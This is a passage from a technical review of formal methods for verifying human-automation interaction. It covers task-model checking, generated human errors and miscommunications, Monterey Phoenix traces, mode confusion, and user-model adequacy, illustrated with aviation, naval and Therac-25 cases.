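The machine model is another set of variables and rules, and the analyst joins the two. In Bolton and colleagues' example, a car with cruise control approaches a traffic light through seven distance intervals. The machine part records whether cruise control is on and at what speed. The environment part changes the light and may add merging traffic. The task part has activities for keeping speed, avoiding traffic and responding to the light. At each interval the driver performs one action, or several at once, and then the car, the light and the traffic update. Two yes-or-no variables coordinate the parts. One is true when the interface is ready for input, and the other is true when the driver has acted.

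The driver part of the model receives only what a driver is assumed to be able to perceive. This includes the car's speed but not whether cruise control is on, so the driver has to infer that from whether the car slows when they take their foot off the pedal. The driver can get this wrong and be mistaken about the mode, a problem that has its own modelling methods.

Finally, the analyst specifies a property that the joint model should have. This is usually written in temporal logic, where G before a statement means that it holds in every state of every possible sequence, and F means that it will hold eventually. The property for the cruise-control model was that the driver never runs a red light.

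The checker begins with the initial states, applies every rule whose conditions hold, and does the same with each new state until it finds no more. If the property holds in every state, it is proved, though only for the model. Otherwise the checker returns a counterexample, a trace that ends in a violation.

For the altitude-hold example, let the precondition of "take over" be that the display has changed. The property is that the autopilot never disconnects while "take over" is unfinished:

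*G not (autopilot = disconnected and take over ≠ Done)*

With one step for every four minutes, the counterexample has four states.

| State | Control travel | Autopilot | Display | "Take over" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Engaged | "altitude hold" | Ready |
| 2 | 60% | Engaged | "altitude hold" | Ready |
| 3 | 80% | Engaged | "altitude hold" | Ready |
| 4 | 100% | Disconnected | "altitude hold" | Ready |

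"Take over" stays at Ready because the display never changes.

Suppose the designers add a message at 80%. The precondition now holds in state 3, but the checker can still find a counterexample in which the autopilot disconnects before the pilot has finished. This is because the model doesn't yet include the fact that a step lasts 4 minutes and a takeover takes 2. The analyst has to add a rule that the pilot finishes within the step, much as the cruise-control model gives the driver a turn at each interval. If pilots sometimes take longer than the rule assumes, the proof will overstate how safe the design is.

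### Generating human errors

In the models so far, the operator follows the procedure perfectly. Bolton and Bass describe three ways to add mistakes without making the analyst imagine each one. The first replaces every action with a small structure that lets the person perform it, skip it, repeat it or do something else. Bolton and Bass developed the second in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*. It applies to the conditions for activities rather than to individual actions, so a person whose attention slips may start an activity whose precondition is false, repeat it at the wrong time or leave it out. The third corrupts messages between people. In all three, a counter caps the number of errors in any one trace, and the analyst can start at zero and raise the cap until something fails.

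Researchers tried the first method on a model of a radiation therapy machine based on the Therac-25. Its x-ray mode uses roughly 100 times the beam current of its electron mode and needs a spreader in the beam to protect the patient. They found that a technician who selected x-ray mode by accident, corrected the mistake and started treatment too quickly could deliver an unshielded x-ray beam. Accidents with the real machine were already well documented, so this result shows that the method can find a known hazard. The second method showed that skipping a step could make a pain-medication pump deliver the wrong prescription, and a simple change to the pump's interface prevented this error.

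### A case study: three ways to pass on a heading

The extension for teams, EOFM with communications (EOFMC), lets several people share a task. Its com operator passes a value from a speaker to one or more listeners, each of whom remembers it separately. The translator generates miscommunications by adding a faulty version of every message, in which the speaker may say any possible value and each listener may hear any possible value.

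Bolton (2015), in *Model Checking Human–Human Communication Protocols Using Task Models and Miscommunication Generation*, used this to test how an air traffic controller gives two pilots a new heading. One pilot flies and the other monitors. The flying pilot dials the heading into a window on the autopilot's control panel and then engages it. The property was that the window shows the intended heading whenever the change is complete:

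*G (heading change = Done → heading in window = heading intended)*

A procedure that never finished would pass this test trivially, so Bolton also checked that the change always finishes and that the model cannot get stuck. He reduced the possible headings to one correct value and three incorrect ones, enough for all three people to be wrong in different ways.

In the first protocol, the monitoring pilot reads the heading back to the controller, who starts again if the readback is wrong. The flying pilot dials in the heading. The monitoring pilot then points at the heading window and reads the value aloud, and the flying pilot engages the heading if it matches what he or she thinks the controller said. Bolton found a failure in this protocol, wrote a second to fix it, then found another failure and wrote a third.

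| Protocol | No errors | Up to 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Holds (6,410 states) | Fails (75,450) | – | – |
| Second | Holds (6,282) | Holds (60,207) | Fails (131,614) | – |
| Third | Holds (25,893) | Holds (35,043) | Holds (144,305) | Fails (262,423) |

Each search took less than 3 seconds. A single mishearing can make the first protocol fail. The flying pilot mishears the heading the controller gives, but the monitoring pilot hears it correctly and reads it back, so the controller is satisfied. The flying pilot then dials the wrong heading. The monitoring pilot reads that heading aloud from the window, and because it matches what the flying pilot thought the controller said, the flying pilot engages it.

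This is the kind of communication gap a joint model should reveal. The monitoring pilot remembers the right heading while reading out the wrong one, and the protocol doesn't require that pilot to compare them. The second protocol requires the comparison, and if the two headings differ, the pilots ask the controller to repeat the heading. It fails only when both pilots mishear the heading as the same wrong value and the controller then mishears their wrong readback as the right one. In the third protocol, the controller reads the heading out once more at the end. Three errors can still make it fail, because both pilots can mishear the final readback as well.

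Each redesign let the protocol tolerate one more error, but the third required more radio traffic from people who are already busy. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often such errors occur, which the model does not include. The model also treats all mishearings alike, although people are more likely to confuse headings that sound similar. The protocols are generic, and Bolton advised checking them again after adapting them to any particular airline or aircraft.

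Readbacks did well in a nuclear setting too. Bolton and Bass describe a comparison of two protocols for engineers diagnosing alarms at a power plant. With readbacks, the team reached correct conclusions despite any number of miscommunications and up to one slip of attention. The other protocol, in which colleagues only confirmed or contradicted each other, did worse.

The message generator, however, has a serious weakness in finding undisclosed limitations. It can alter a message but, as Bolton acknowledged, it cannot produce a case in which no information gets through. The altitude-hold autopilot sends no message, so the generator has nothing to alter. An analyst can write this silence into the machine model by hand, as in the four-state counterexample, but only after thinking of the possibility.

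### Monterey Phoenix: listing what each party can do

Monterey Phoenix makes it easier to include cases where a party stays silent, because the analyst describes each party's possible behaviour separately and adds the links between them afterwards. Mikhail Auguston developed it at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and his first papers on it, listed in the school's *Documentation*, date from 2009.

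A model consists of events, which can stand for anything a person, machine or environment does. The two basic relations between events are that one precedes another and that one includes others. For each party, the analyst writes a grammar of events that may come in sequence, be optional, repeat or exclude each other. Coordination rules then link events from different parties. From the grammars and rules, the tool generates every possible trace up to a bound called the scope, the maximum number of times an event can repeat.

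The simplest case in the Naval Postgraduate School's *MP examples* (2014) has one task that sends any number of messages and another that receives any number. At scope 2, each can act zero, one or two times, so there are nine combinations. A coordination rule pairs every "send" with a later "receive", which leaves three. In three of the six combinations it removes, one task sends a message that the other never receives.

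An analyst looking for communication gaps should therefore be wary of such rules, since they can remove the failures the analyst is trying to find. Giammarco (2017) recommends treating interactions as constraints that the modeller can relax or tighten. In one of her examples, a drone keeps tracking an object after its fuel has fallen to the level at which it should return, and then crashes or makes an emergency landing. Nobody had specified this behaviour or ruled it out.

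The main difference from EOFM is that a model checker tests a property someone has already thought of, whereas Monterey Phoenix produces a list in which the analyst may notice something unexpected. Giammarco (2022), in *Acquisition Decision Support with Monterey Phoenix*, argued that tools built around known and wanted behaviour regularly underestimate how much else can happen. However, later versions of the EOFM translator generate some properties automatically, such as that every activity can start and will eventually finish, and checking these revealed an unanticipated problem in the landing-checklist model.

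### Two lost underwater vehicles

*Exposing Bad Behavior in Operational Systems* (Philips, 2024) applied Monterey Phoenix to a naval mission in which two unmanned underwater vehicles search the seabed along a data cable. Philips illustrated the method with a smaller case in which one system has five possible paths and another has three. This gives 15 combinations, but two links between the systems cut them to five. The full mission model had 4,617 outcomes even after he removed those that were illogical, irrelevant or outside its scope.

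In one of these outcomes, the navy loses both vehicles. The first hits an object that it failed to detect and can no longer move. The second finishes its own area and goes to a rendezvous point to exchange information. It receives nothing from the first, which under its instructions means that the first area is still unsearched, so it goes to search that area and hits the same object.

The silence fails the clarity condition, as the "altitude hold" display does, because it could mean either an unfinished search or a wrecked vehicle, and these call for different actions. Philips traced the problem to a change in requirements. The programme had added the rendezvous and then had to decide what a vehicle should do if its partner did not make contact. It prioritised completing the survey, which sends the second vehicle towards whatever stopped the first. Philips suggested offsetting the two search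 tracks. He thought a model of one vehicle alone would have hidden the problem.

Building and verifying the models took four weeks and cost $30,000. The analysis that found the problem took another week and cost $6,000. Philips estimated a 0.7% chance of a catastrophic collision on a 24-hour mission, a 50% chance that the second vehicle's track passes close enough to hit the same object, and a replacement cost of $1.5 million. If that is the price of one vehicle, the risk of losing the second vehicle costs an average of about $5,250 per mission, and the modelling and analysis would pay for themselves after seven missions if the new tracks removed the risk completely.

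That result looks good on paper, but it comes from a single case and from estimated risks. The part of the mission that Philips modelled in detail contains only machines and their surroundings, so the study demonstrates the search but does not test any assumptions about people.

### Every trace of the altitude-hold example

A pilot can be added to such a model in one line. The version below extends the invented case in three ways. The ice may stop building up at minute 10, the designers may have provided a message at minute 8, and a pilot who is not busy may look out and see ice on the wings. In Monterey Phoenix notation, where a vertical bar separates alternatives, the three parties are:

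```
ROOT Ice:        ( stops | continues );
ROOT Autopilot:  hold_altitude
                 ( send_message | send_nothing )
                 ( disconnect | no_disconnect );
ROOT Pilot:      ( free | busy )
                 ( take_over | carry_on );
```

Without any rules there are 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 combinations, many of them absurd. Two rules remove these. The first is that the autopilot disconnects at its limit if and only if the ice continues and the pilot carries on, which leaves 16 combinations. The second is that a busy pilot takes over only after a message, which removes two more and leaves 14 traces.

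| Message at minute 8 | Pilot | Traces | Pilot takes over | Autopilot disconnects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Free | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Sent | Busy | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| None | Free | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| None | Busy | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Exactly one trace has a busy pilot, no message and a disconnection. In each of the other three traces with a disconnection, the pilot has a cue, either the message or the visible ice, and the model also contains a trace in which the pilot responds to the same cue by taking over. The model has no such trace for a busy pilot who gets no message, so if the ice continues, the outcome does not depend on the pilot. Comparing traces this way helps an analyst distinguish a missing message from a possible operator error.

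The other trace in the bottom row differs only in that the ice stops at minute 10. By then the autopilot has used 90% of its control travel, and the flight continues without anyone knowing this. A fleet could make many such flights before one ended badly, so a record of safe operation is weak evidence that the gap is absent.

If the designers delete "send_nothing", eight traces remain. Two still end in disconnection, both after the pilot does not act on a message, and the analyst can then ask whether the message was clear. Some traces are far more likely than others, so four disconnections in 14 traces does not mean that 29% of flights end that way. Monterey Phoenix can attach probabilities to events, but the analyst has to get them from another source.

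### The price of searching everything

Fourteen traces fit on a page, but the number grows quickly as activities are added. Ten activities with three values each have up to 59,049 combinations, and twenty have up to about 3.5 billion. Rules exclude many of these, but the growth is still steep. In Bolton's heading protocols, allowing one more miscommunication multiplied the number of states by roughly five to eight. Computer scientists call this state explosion, and it limits how much of a real cockpit or control room an analyst can put into one model.

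A symbolic model checker can check larger models because it handles large sets of states together instead of one by one. Bolton and colleagues used one on test models with more than half a trillion states. The translation can also produce fewer states. Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2016) realised in *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses* that the state of most activities follows from the states of the actions below them, so the model need not store it separately. This cut one model of the pain-medication pump from 4,072,083 states to 15,388, and the checking time from 90.4 seconds to 5.6. In their tests with one to ten tasks, however, the number of states still grew exponentially, so the improvement allows larger models but does not remove the limit.

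Analysts can also simplify the model, as Bolton did when he replaced 360 possible headings with four values. As a result, his model cannot represent a pilot confusing two headings that sound alike. Analysts can instead give up certainty and use statistical model checking, which runs many random traces and estimates how often a property fails. *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), which is about robots that help people to dress, cites a study that used this method on service robots and the people around them. However, a random sample can easily miss a rare trace, which may be the one the analyst needs to find.

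Monterey Phoenix limits computation by keeping the scope small, but the number of traces and the run time still grow with scope. *Model of OODA Loop* (Dyer, Giammarco and Gallup, 2022), which models a four-stage decision cycle, reported 2 traces at scope 1, 12 at scope 2 and 39 at scope 3. The first two runs took less than a second each and the third took about 1.2 minutes. The argument for small scopes is the small scope hypothesis, which holds that most errors show up in small examples. According to the Naval Postgraduate School, users have found many consequential errors with one, two or three repetitions.

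The 737 MAX fits the hypothesis fairly well, since scope 2 would have included the two uncorrected MCAS activations that were enough to drive the stabiliser to its limit. The altitude-hold example can be a counterexample, depending on the step size. If each repetition adds one minute of ice, a run at scope 3 stops at 55% of control travel and contains no disconnection. If each repetition adds four minutes, the same scope reaches 100%. The value of a guarantee that the list is complete up to a bound therefore depends on the modeller's choice of steps.

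Nobody is likely to study 4,617 outcomes one at a time, so the tool lets users search for combinations of events. To find communication gaps, they can search for traces in which a limitation arises and a failure follows with no message in between. But a search finds only events that the modeller included. Wang and Pinto (2023) point out in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that a formal proof covers every case in the model, whereas a simulation tests chosen scenarios. They also note that people are much harder to model than machines, which engineers design themselves. In the 14 traces above, a pilot who takes over after receiving the message has understood it correctly, but a real pilot might read it and form the wrong idea of what the autopilot is about to do.

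## Beliefs: comparing the machine with the operator's picture of it

A pilot who is mistaken about what the autopilot is doing can follow a procedure exactly and still do the wrong thing. One form of this mistake is mode confusion, in which the operator is wrong about which operating mode the machine is in.

*A Formal Framework for the Analysis of Human-Machine Interactions* (Combéfis, 2013) recounts a similar mistake by operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open but appeared closed on the control panel, and the operators ran the reactor as if the valve were closed until part of the core melted. The panel breached the clarity condition because it looked the same in two machine states that required different actions. This is the central fault in what follows.

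To find such faults before an accident, an analyst describes the machine twice, once as it is and once as the operator believes it to be. The second description is the user model. The analyst then looks for places where the two descriptions differ.

### Two descriptions of one machine

Both descriptions can take the form of a labelled transition system, which is a map of everything a machine can do. It has four parts, usually written ⟨*S*, *L*, *s*₀, →⟩:

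- *S* is a finite set of states.
- *L* is a finite set of labels for the events that the operator can see.
- *s*₀ is the state in which the machine starts.
- → is the set of permitted moves, each made up of a state, a label and the next state.

Events that the operator cannot see all get the same label, τ (tau). An example is ice pushing the altitude-hold autopilot from 79% to 80% of its control travel. Combéfis divides visible events into commands, which the operator initiates (such as pressing the disconnect button), and observations, which the machine produces (such as a warning horn).

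Combéfis builds on the work of Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann, who place an interface between the machine model and the user model. The interface shows some events as they are, hides others, and "masks" the rest by showing different events as if they were the same. For example, a cockpit that used one chime for both "ice detected" and "ice detector failed" would mask the difference between them. The user model can contain only what the interface shows and what the operator has learned from manuals and training.

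### Running the two models side by side

Degani and Heymann divide the machine's states into specification classes, the modes the operator has to tell apart to do the task. They require that the operator can always work out which mode the machine is in and which it will enter next.

The two models then start together. A visible event moves both of them, but a τ moves only the machine model, because the operator has no reason to change their mind. Each step produces a pair made up of the machine's state and the state the operator believes it is in. The analyst, or a program, examines every pair that can arise. Degani and Heymann give names to the defects this can reveal:

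- In an *error state*, the machine is in one mode and the user model is in another.
- In a *blocking state*, an event can occur that the operator does not know about.
- In a *restricting state*, the operator could trigger a mode change that is missing from the user model.
- In an *augmenting state*, the user model contains an action that the machine will not accept.

A user model written from the 737 MAX crew manual would have had no event for MCAS moving the stabiliser, so the joint run would have reached a blocking state as soon as MCAS activated. If the analyst had treated the movement as visible but indistinguishable from ordinary speed trim, the run would have reached an error state instead. Neither result depends on how quickly pilots react, which Boeing misjudged. However, the analyst would have had to know about MCAS to include it in the machine model.

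### Deriving the ambiguity in the altitude-hold example

The altitude-hold autopilot needs only three states here: ample margin (below 80% of control travel), low margin (from 80% up to 100%) and disconnected (at 100%). To isolate one problem, we assume the makers have already corrected the display so that it changes when the autopilot disconnects.

| State | Display | Right action |
|---|---|---|
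| Ample margin | "altitude hold" | Leave the autopilot on |
| Low margin | "altitude hold" | Take over |
| Disconnected | "autopilot off" | Recover the aircraft by hand |

Let *d*(*s*) be the display in state *s* and *a*(*s*) the right action. A pilot who goes by the display needs a rule *r* that turns each display into the right action, so that

*r*(*d*(*s*)) = *a*(*s*) for every state *s*.

The first row requires *r*("altitude hold") to be "leave the autopilot on". The second requires *r*("altitude hold") to be "take over". No rule can satisfy both, so the pilot cannot learn one, however good the training. A pilot who always leaves the autopilot on will be wrong in the second state, and one who always takes over will be wrong in the first. In general, a display is ambiguous if the machine can reach two states *s* and *s*′ for which

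*d*(*s*) = *d*(*s*′) but *a*(*s*) ≠ *a*(*s*′).

The joint run reveals the same fault. The user model has a single state, "holding", for the first two rows. The models begin at (ample, holding), then a τ transition moves only the machine, giving (low, holding). If ample and low belong to different specification classes, "holding" cannot match both, so one of these pairs is an error state.

A lamp that lights at 80% and reads "low margin" gives each of the three states a different display, and the rule exists. The operator can now observe the move from ample to low, which was a τ before, so the user model changes with the machine, from (ample, ample) to (low, low), and the error state is gone. One lamp is enough because there are only two actions to distinguish.

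The makers could also remove the ambiguity without changing the display, by instructing pilots to fly by hand whenever there is ice. The right action would then be the same in both states, so it would no longer matter that they look alike. However, pilots would lose the autopilot's help on every icy flight, including those on which it would have worked.

This derivation leaves out the operator's memory. If the lamp lit for a second and went out, the display would afterwards be the same in both states, but a pilot who had seen the flash would know which one the autopilot was in. A full analysis therefore compares everything the operator has seen so far, not only the current display. With the original display this makes no difference, because nothing visible happens as the margin goes from ample to low. A pilot with a stopwatch could work out the margin, but only because the ice in this invented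 example builds up at a known, constant rate.

### The aircraft that did not level off

John Rushby, a computer scientist, was among the first to search for mode confusion with formal methods. He and his colleagues began with an incident from NASA research on crews in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One aircraft climbed through the altitude at which it should have levelled off. On these aircraft the pilot chooses how to climb, either at a fixed vertical speed or at a fixed airspeed. Separately, the pilot can arm a "capture", which makes the autopilot level off at a target altitude. The events, as Combéfis retells them, were these:

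| Event | What the autopilot will do at 5,000 feet | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| At 2,100 feet, the pilot sets a target of 5,000 feet and a climb of 2,000 feet per minute | Level off | Level off |
| At 4,000 feet, the pilot switches to a climb at fixed airspeed | Level off | Level off |
| Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot begins the capture by itself | Level off | Level off |
| Seconds later, the pilot selects a climb of 4,000 feet per minute | Keep climbing | Level off |

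The pilot had already changed the type of climb once without affecting the capture, and had reason to think a second change would be just as harmless. But once the autopilot had begun to level off, selecting a vertical speed cancelled the capture. In Rushby's model, the start of the capture is a silent event, so the pilot's picture of the autopilot doesn't change even though the pilot's next input will now have a different effect.

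Rushby's group first found the divergence by inspecting two diagrams, one of the autopilot and one of the pilot's picture of it. In 2002 he automated the search with a model checker called Murφ. His model had two variables for the autopilot, recording its pitch mode and whether the capture was armed, and one for the pilot, recording whether the pilot believed a capture was set. The property to check was that the belief is always correct:

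*pilot expects capture = (autopilot is levelling off, or capture is armed)*

The checker explored every state and returned a sequence that broke the property, the same sequence the crew had flown. An indicator showing when the capture starts might prevent the confusion, as might a redesign in which setting a new vertical speed no longer cancels the capture.

Rushby knew the answer in advance, and Combéfis points out that the method partly depends on this, because an analyst has to suspect which belief will go wrong in order to write the property. The search can also be no better than the model of the pilot it uses. Buth (2004) removed one inconvenience by writing the autopilot and the pilot as separate models and using another checker, FDR2, to compare them. FDR2 tested whether both could produce the same sequences of events, and then whether one could refuse an event that the other had to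 accept. Buth still had to know roughly where the confusion lay to model the right part of the system, and it was hard to translate the checker's error reports back into cockpit events.

### TAROM flight 381

The MD-88 analysis needed only a few modes. In other automation surprises, the mode change depends on quantities that vary continuously, such as speed. On 24 September 1994, an Airbus A310 of the Romanian airline TAROM was approaching Paris Orly when its speed passed the limit for its flap setting. The automatic speed protection triggered a mode change that the crew had not commanded. Thrust increased, and the aircraft pitched up steeply and stalled. The crew regained control and everyone survived.

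Gelman, Feigh and Rushby (2013), in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation*, used the incident to test the two methods in combination. They found that model checking alone has difficulty with a system of this kind and that simulation can make up for some of its limitations. Model checking is good at establishing that an uncommanded mode change can happen. But to keep the model finite, the analyst has to divide speed, altitude and thrust into a few bands, and whether the aircraft stalls may depend on values inside a band. A simulation calculates these quantities from moment to moment as the pilot and the automation act on them, so it can follow a mode change through to the pitch-up, but only on the flights the analyst chooses to run.

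Gelman and colleagues judged the combination suitable for finding such surprises early in design. Their evidence is one incident involving a speed protection logic that Airbus no longer used. Investigators had already established the incident's cause, so it shows only that the two methods together can recover a known surprise, not that they can find a new one.

### Full control: what an operator needs to believe

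Rushby's method tests a user model that someone has supplied. Combéfis started from the machine instead and asked what an operator would have to believe in order to use all of it without being surprised. His answer is a property called full control. A user model allows full control of a machine if two conditions hold for every pair (*s*, *u*) that the joint run can reach, where *s* is the machine's state and *u* is the user model's:

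*commands possible in s = commands possible in u*

*observations possible in s ⊆ observations possible in u*

"Possible" includes anything that can happen after one or more τ events, so the operator may have to wait for a command to work. The symbol ⊆ means the operator must expect every observation the machine could produce, but may also expect some that never come. The conditions differ because the operator decides when to give a command, but observations arrive whether or not the operator is ready.

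Combéfis illustrates the possible mismatches with a customer who has a mistaken picture of a coffee machine.

| Mismatch | In the coffee example | Does full control allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| The machine can produce an observation that the operator does not expect | An alert that the coffee has run out | No |
| The operator expects an observation that never comes | A free coffee | Yes |
| The machine accepts a command that the operator does not know about | A coin for another cup | No |
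| The operator expects to give a command that the machine refuses | A second coin for the same cup | No |

The third mismatch does not surprise anyone. Combéfis still excludes it because he also wants operators to be able to use everything the machine offers, but he discusses a looser requirement that permits it.

For some machines, no user model allows full control. In his smallest example, a machine accepts command 1 or command 2, but it can silently move to a state in which only command 2 works. An operator who has done nothing and seen nothing may then find command 1 refused, which no user model could have predicted. The solution is a display, like the lamp in the altitude-hold example. If the display shows one value before the silent move and a different one after it, the operator can tell which commands will work, and a suitable user model exists. The proof assumes that the operator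 reads the display and gives the command in the same instant, but a real display can change between the two.

When an adequate user model does exist, there are usually many of them. The smallest is the most useful, because it makes for shorter manuals and is easier to remember. One of Combéfis's three algorithms for computing it works as follows:

1. It sorts every possible sequence of visible events into three groups. The user model has to include whatever the machine can do. It must exclude any sequence in which the operator gives a command that the machine refuses. Sequences that contain an observation the machine never produces at that point are optional.
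2. It groups the machine states that the operator could be in after the same visible events, since the operator cannot tell them apart.
3. It draws up a table of all pairs of these groups and crosses out each pair in which one group must accept a sequence that the other must reject. It then crosses out every pair from which some event leads to a pair already crossed out, and repeats this until nothing changes.
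4. It merges groups that are compatible with one another, choosing the fewest merged groups that cover the whole machine and in which each event leads to only one merged group.

Most of the reduction comes from the optional sequences. One of Combéfis's examples is a machine with four states that can either produce observation 1 or silently change state and then produce observation 2. Step 2 reduces it to three states. The smallest user model has one state, in which the operator is ready for either observation at any time. This model allows sequences that the machine never produces, such as observation 1 twice in a row, but these do no harm.

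The smallest model need not be unique. State C may be compatible with both B and D even though B and D are incompatible, so the designers can choose which pair to teach as one state. The computing time can grow exponentially with the number of machine states. Combéfis nevertheless applied his algorithms to a large autopilot model from a toolset for designers of automation interfaces.

However, full control misses the problem in the altitude-hold example. The pilot can take over at 50% of control travel or at 90%, so the same command works in the ample and low states, and "autopilot off" can follow from either. A user model with a single "holding" state therefore meets both conditions. An algorithm that computes the smallest user model would merge the two states by design, and a manual based on the result would leave out the margin. The conditions cover what the operator *can* do, but the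 pilot's problem is knowing what they *should* do. An analyst looking for undisclosed limitations has to add this distinction by putting ample and low in different modes, as in Degani and Heymann's specification classes. Combéfis's variant for this purpose computes the smallest user model that keeps the modes separate.

### What the operator is in a position to know

A third approach begins with the information an operator has and works out what they could possibly conclude from it. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, adapted a logic of knowledge that computer scientists had developed mainly for networks of machines. Each party has a local state, which contains all the information available to it at that moment. Two moments are indistinguishable to the operator if the operator's local state is the same in both, even if they belong to different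 flights. The operator knows a fact φ, written *K*φ, under this condition:

*Kφ is true at a moment if φ is true at every moment the operator cannot distinguish from it.*

At minute 8 of the altitude-hold flight, the margin is low, but the pilot's local state is the same as at minute 4, when the margin was ample. Because the pilot cannot rule out being at minute 4, they do not know that the margin is low, even if they guess correctly.

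This definition credits people with too much. Anyone who knows some facts would also know everything that follows from them, so a chess player would know the result of the game after the first move. It also makes false knowledge impossible, although operators often hold false beliefs. Moses and Shamo therefore add a second, bounded kind of knowledge, which they build up in three steps:

1. The operator reads the interface. A pilot on final approach sees that the flaps are not fully extended and the landing gear is up.
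2. The operator draws the conclusions that training has made automatic, such as that the aircraft is not ready to land.
3. The operator applies a fixed list of inferences from their mental model, once only. The pilot concludes that they should climb away and try again.

Limiting the last step to a single round roughly represents someone with little time to think. Bounded knowledge can be wrong, so Moses and Shamo set two standards for it. It is sound if everything the operator concludes is true. It is adequate if it is sound and the operator also recognises every unacceptable state of the system. Their example of inadequate knowledge is a pilot whose plane has only a "wheels up" light, because the designer wanted to save money. When the light is off, the wheels may be locked down or still moving, and the pilot can land safely only if they are locked down.

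They then prove a theorem that links the two kinds of knowledge. If the operator's knowledge is sound, a perfect reasoner with the same information would also know anything the operator concludes by limited reasoning. This is useful to designers because it means that if a perfect reasoner could not recognise a bad state from the interface, no operator with sound knowledge can either.

Their case study is again the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine, which massively overdosed six people between 1985 and 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator edited the treatment data so soon after entering it that the machine never registered the change. Moses and Shamo compare two possible runs. In one, the machine finishes processing the original data before the operator edits it, then processes the new data before treatment begins. In the other, the operator edits the data while the machine is still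 processing the original, and treatment begins with the old values. In both runs, the screen then shows that the new data has been entered and treatment is under way, so the operator cannot know whether the patient is getting the right dose. By the theorem, no training could have made the operator's knowledge adequate, so the makers had to change the machine.

The proposed change blocks treatment after an edit and turns the "ready" indicator red until the machine has processed the new values. Moses and Shamo prove that, in their model, this change makes the operator's knowledge adequate. They acknowledge that investigators had already identified the faults in this machine, so the study tests whether the logic can express a known problem and its solution. They also caution against adding a display for every fact an operator might need.

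### Do operators really have a definite picture?

A user model has states and transitions, like a machine, but people's beliefs are probably not so orderly. They may be incomplete, change under stress and differ from one person to the next. If so, a proof about a single user model might not apply to any particular operator.

Researchers who use these models concede much of this. Combéfis says he chose to model operators as always certain what an action will do, and his basic model cannot represent someone who is distracted and misses an observation. Moses and Shamo accept that an operator's mental model of any typical system is incomplete, because there are too many possible behaviours to learn, and that it may come to include false beliefs over time. They add that people have a limited capacity to draw conclusions, especially when time is short. Wen (2023) writes in *Alert of the Second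 Decision-maker* that human decision-making is still a black box, which makes it very difficult to measure how far a person's interpretation differs from a machine's.

How much this objection matters depends on the type of result. Rushby's finding that a pilot with a particular picture of the machine will be surprised depends on whether pilots actually hold that picture. The objection doesn't affect the negative results. The ambiguity derivation and the Therac-25 proof show that no picture would be good enough, because the information never reaches the operator, and a designer can't rely on lucky guesses. The objection does weaken the positive results, because a proof that an adequate user model exists is not evidence that any operator has it.

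The user model can also set a standard for what operators should know, instead of describing what they believe. Combéfis separates the mental model, which an operator has and which changes over time, from the conceptual model, which an algorithm derives from the machine. An analyst can compare the conceptual model with the manual and the training course to check whether the makers are teaching enough. This comparison can show, for example, that a manual leaves out MCAS, and it doesn't require a theory of how pilots think.

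Partial beliefs are easier to represent than the objection suggests. The user model can hold the set of all states that fit what the operator has seen. With the original display, the altitude-hold pilot's set soon becomes {ample, low}, which means the pilot is unable to tell which is true rather than mistaken. The design passes if some single action is right for every state in the set. Wen also allows for degrees of belief, giving the person and the machine each a list of probabilities and measuring the distance between them by cross-entropy. If the machine's probability of a low margin is 100% and the pilot's is 5%, the distance is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If the lamp raises the pilot's probability to 95%, the distance falls to about 0.05. However, no existing instrument measures a pilot's probabilities directly, and the figures in Wen's own worked examples are assumed.

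Analysts can account for differences between people by running several user models. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (Askarpour, 2020), a survey of human models for safety analysis, describes one group that attached levels of certainty to mental models and another that wrote separate versions for naive and experienced users. The psychological simulations ACT-R and Soar are more detailed. They reproduce parts of human memory and reasoning, and can represent errors such as trusting a machine too much. But analysts have to translate these simulations into a formal language before a checker can use them, which takes a lot of work and specialist training. Analysts also have to simplify them heavily to avoid a state explosion, and the simplified versions tend to fit only the case they were made for. Askarpour doubts that a completely realistic formal model of a person is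 a reasonable goal.

Two simple user models show what the "low margin" lamp leaves unsolved. An experienced pilot has learned that the lamp means the autopilot is close to disconnecting, and takes over. A new pilot who has never seen the lamp takes it for a routine status light. The display is unambiguous to both, but the new pilot's user model has no transition for the lamp, so the joint run reaches a blocking state. The makers would have to train pilots to recognise the lamp or give it wording that needs no training, such as "take over now". Even that wording could fail in a cockpit with two pilots, because each may assume it is meant for the other.

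## Roles: who must tell, who must act

Two pilots who both read "take over now" still need to know which of them should fly. That depends on their roles, the tasks the team expects each of them to do. A role comes with some authority, the right to make certain decisions or take certain actions, including taking control from someone else. It may also come with responsibility, the obligation to make sure something turns out well and to answer for it if it doesn't. A machine can have a role and a good deal of authority, but only people and organisations can answer for a failure.

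Flemisch, Baltzer and colleagues, in *Holistic Bow-Tie Model of Meaningful Human Control over Effective Systems*, list ability separately from authority and responsibility. This is useful because a person can have the right to act but lack the skill, time or information to do so.

### Responsibility without information

In the altitude-hold example, the pilot is responsible for the whole flight. While engaged, the autopilot has the authority to move the controls and to disconnect without the pilot's approval, and only the autopilot registers the control travel. The pilot may take over at any moment and is able to fly by hand, but sees no reason to before minute 12, so the right to intervene is of little use until then. On the 737 MAX, crews were responsible for the aircraft but did not know that MCAS had the authority to move the stabiliser.

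An analyst can look for this pattern by listing, for each decision, who is responsible for it, who has the authority to make it and who has the information it requires. For the decision to stop using the autopilot, the pilot is responsible, both the pilot and the autopilot have the authority, and only the autopilot has the information. The designers can then either make the autopilot display its control travel or stop relying on the pilot to make that decision.

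Approval processes can push designers towards the same mismatch. According to Nagy and Miller's *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (2021), the US Navy's weapon-safety reviewers require a detailed code check of any function they rate as critical. This check is impractical for machine learning, but if a human takes part in the function, the reviewers give it a lower rating that requires no check. Designers therefore have a reason to add a human overseer whether or not that person could notice an error. Nagy and Miller propose a method for working out what the overseer would need.

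### Interdependence analysis

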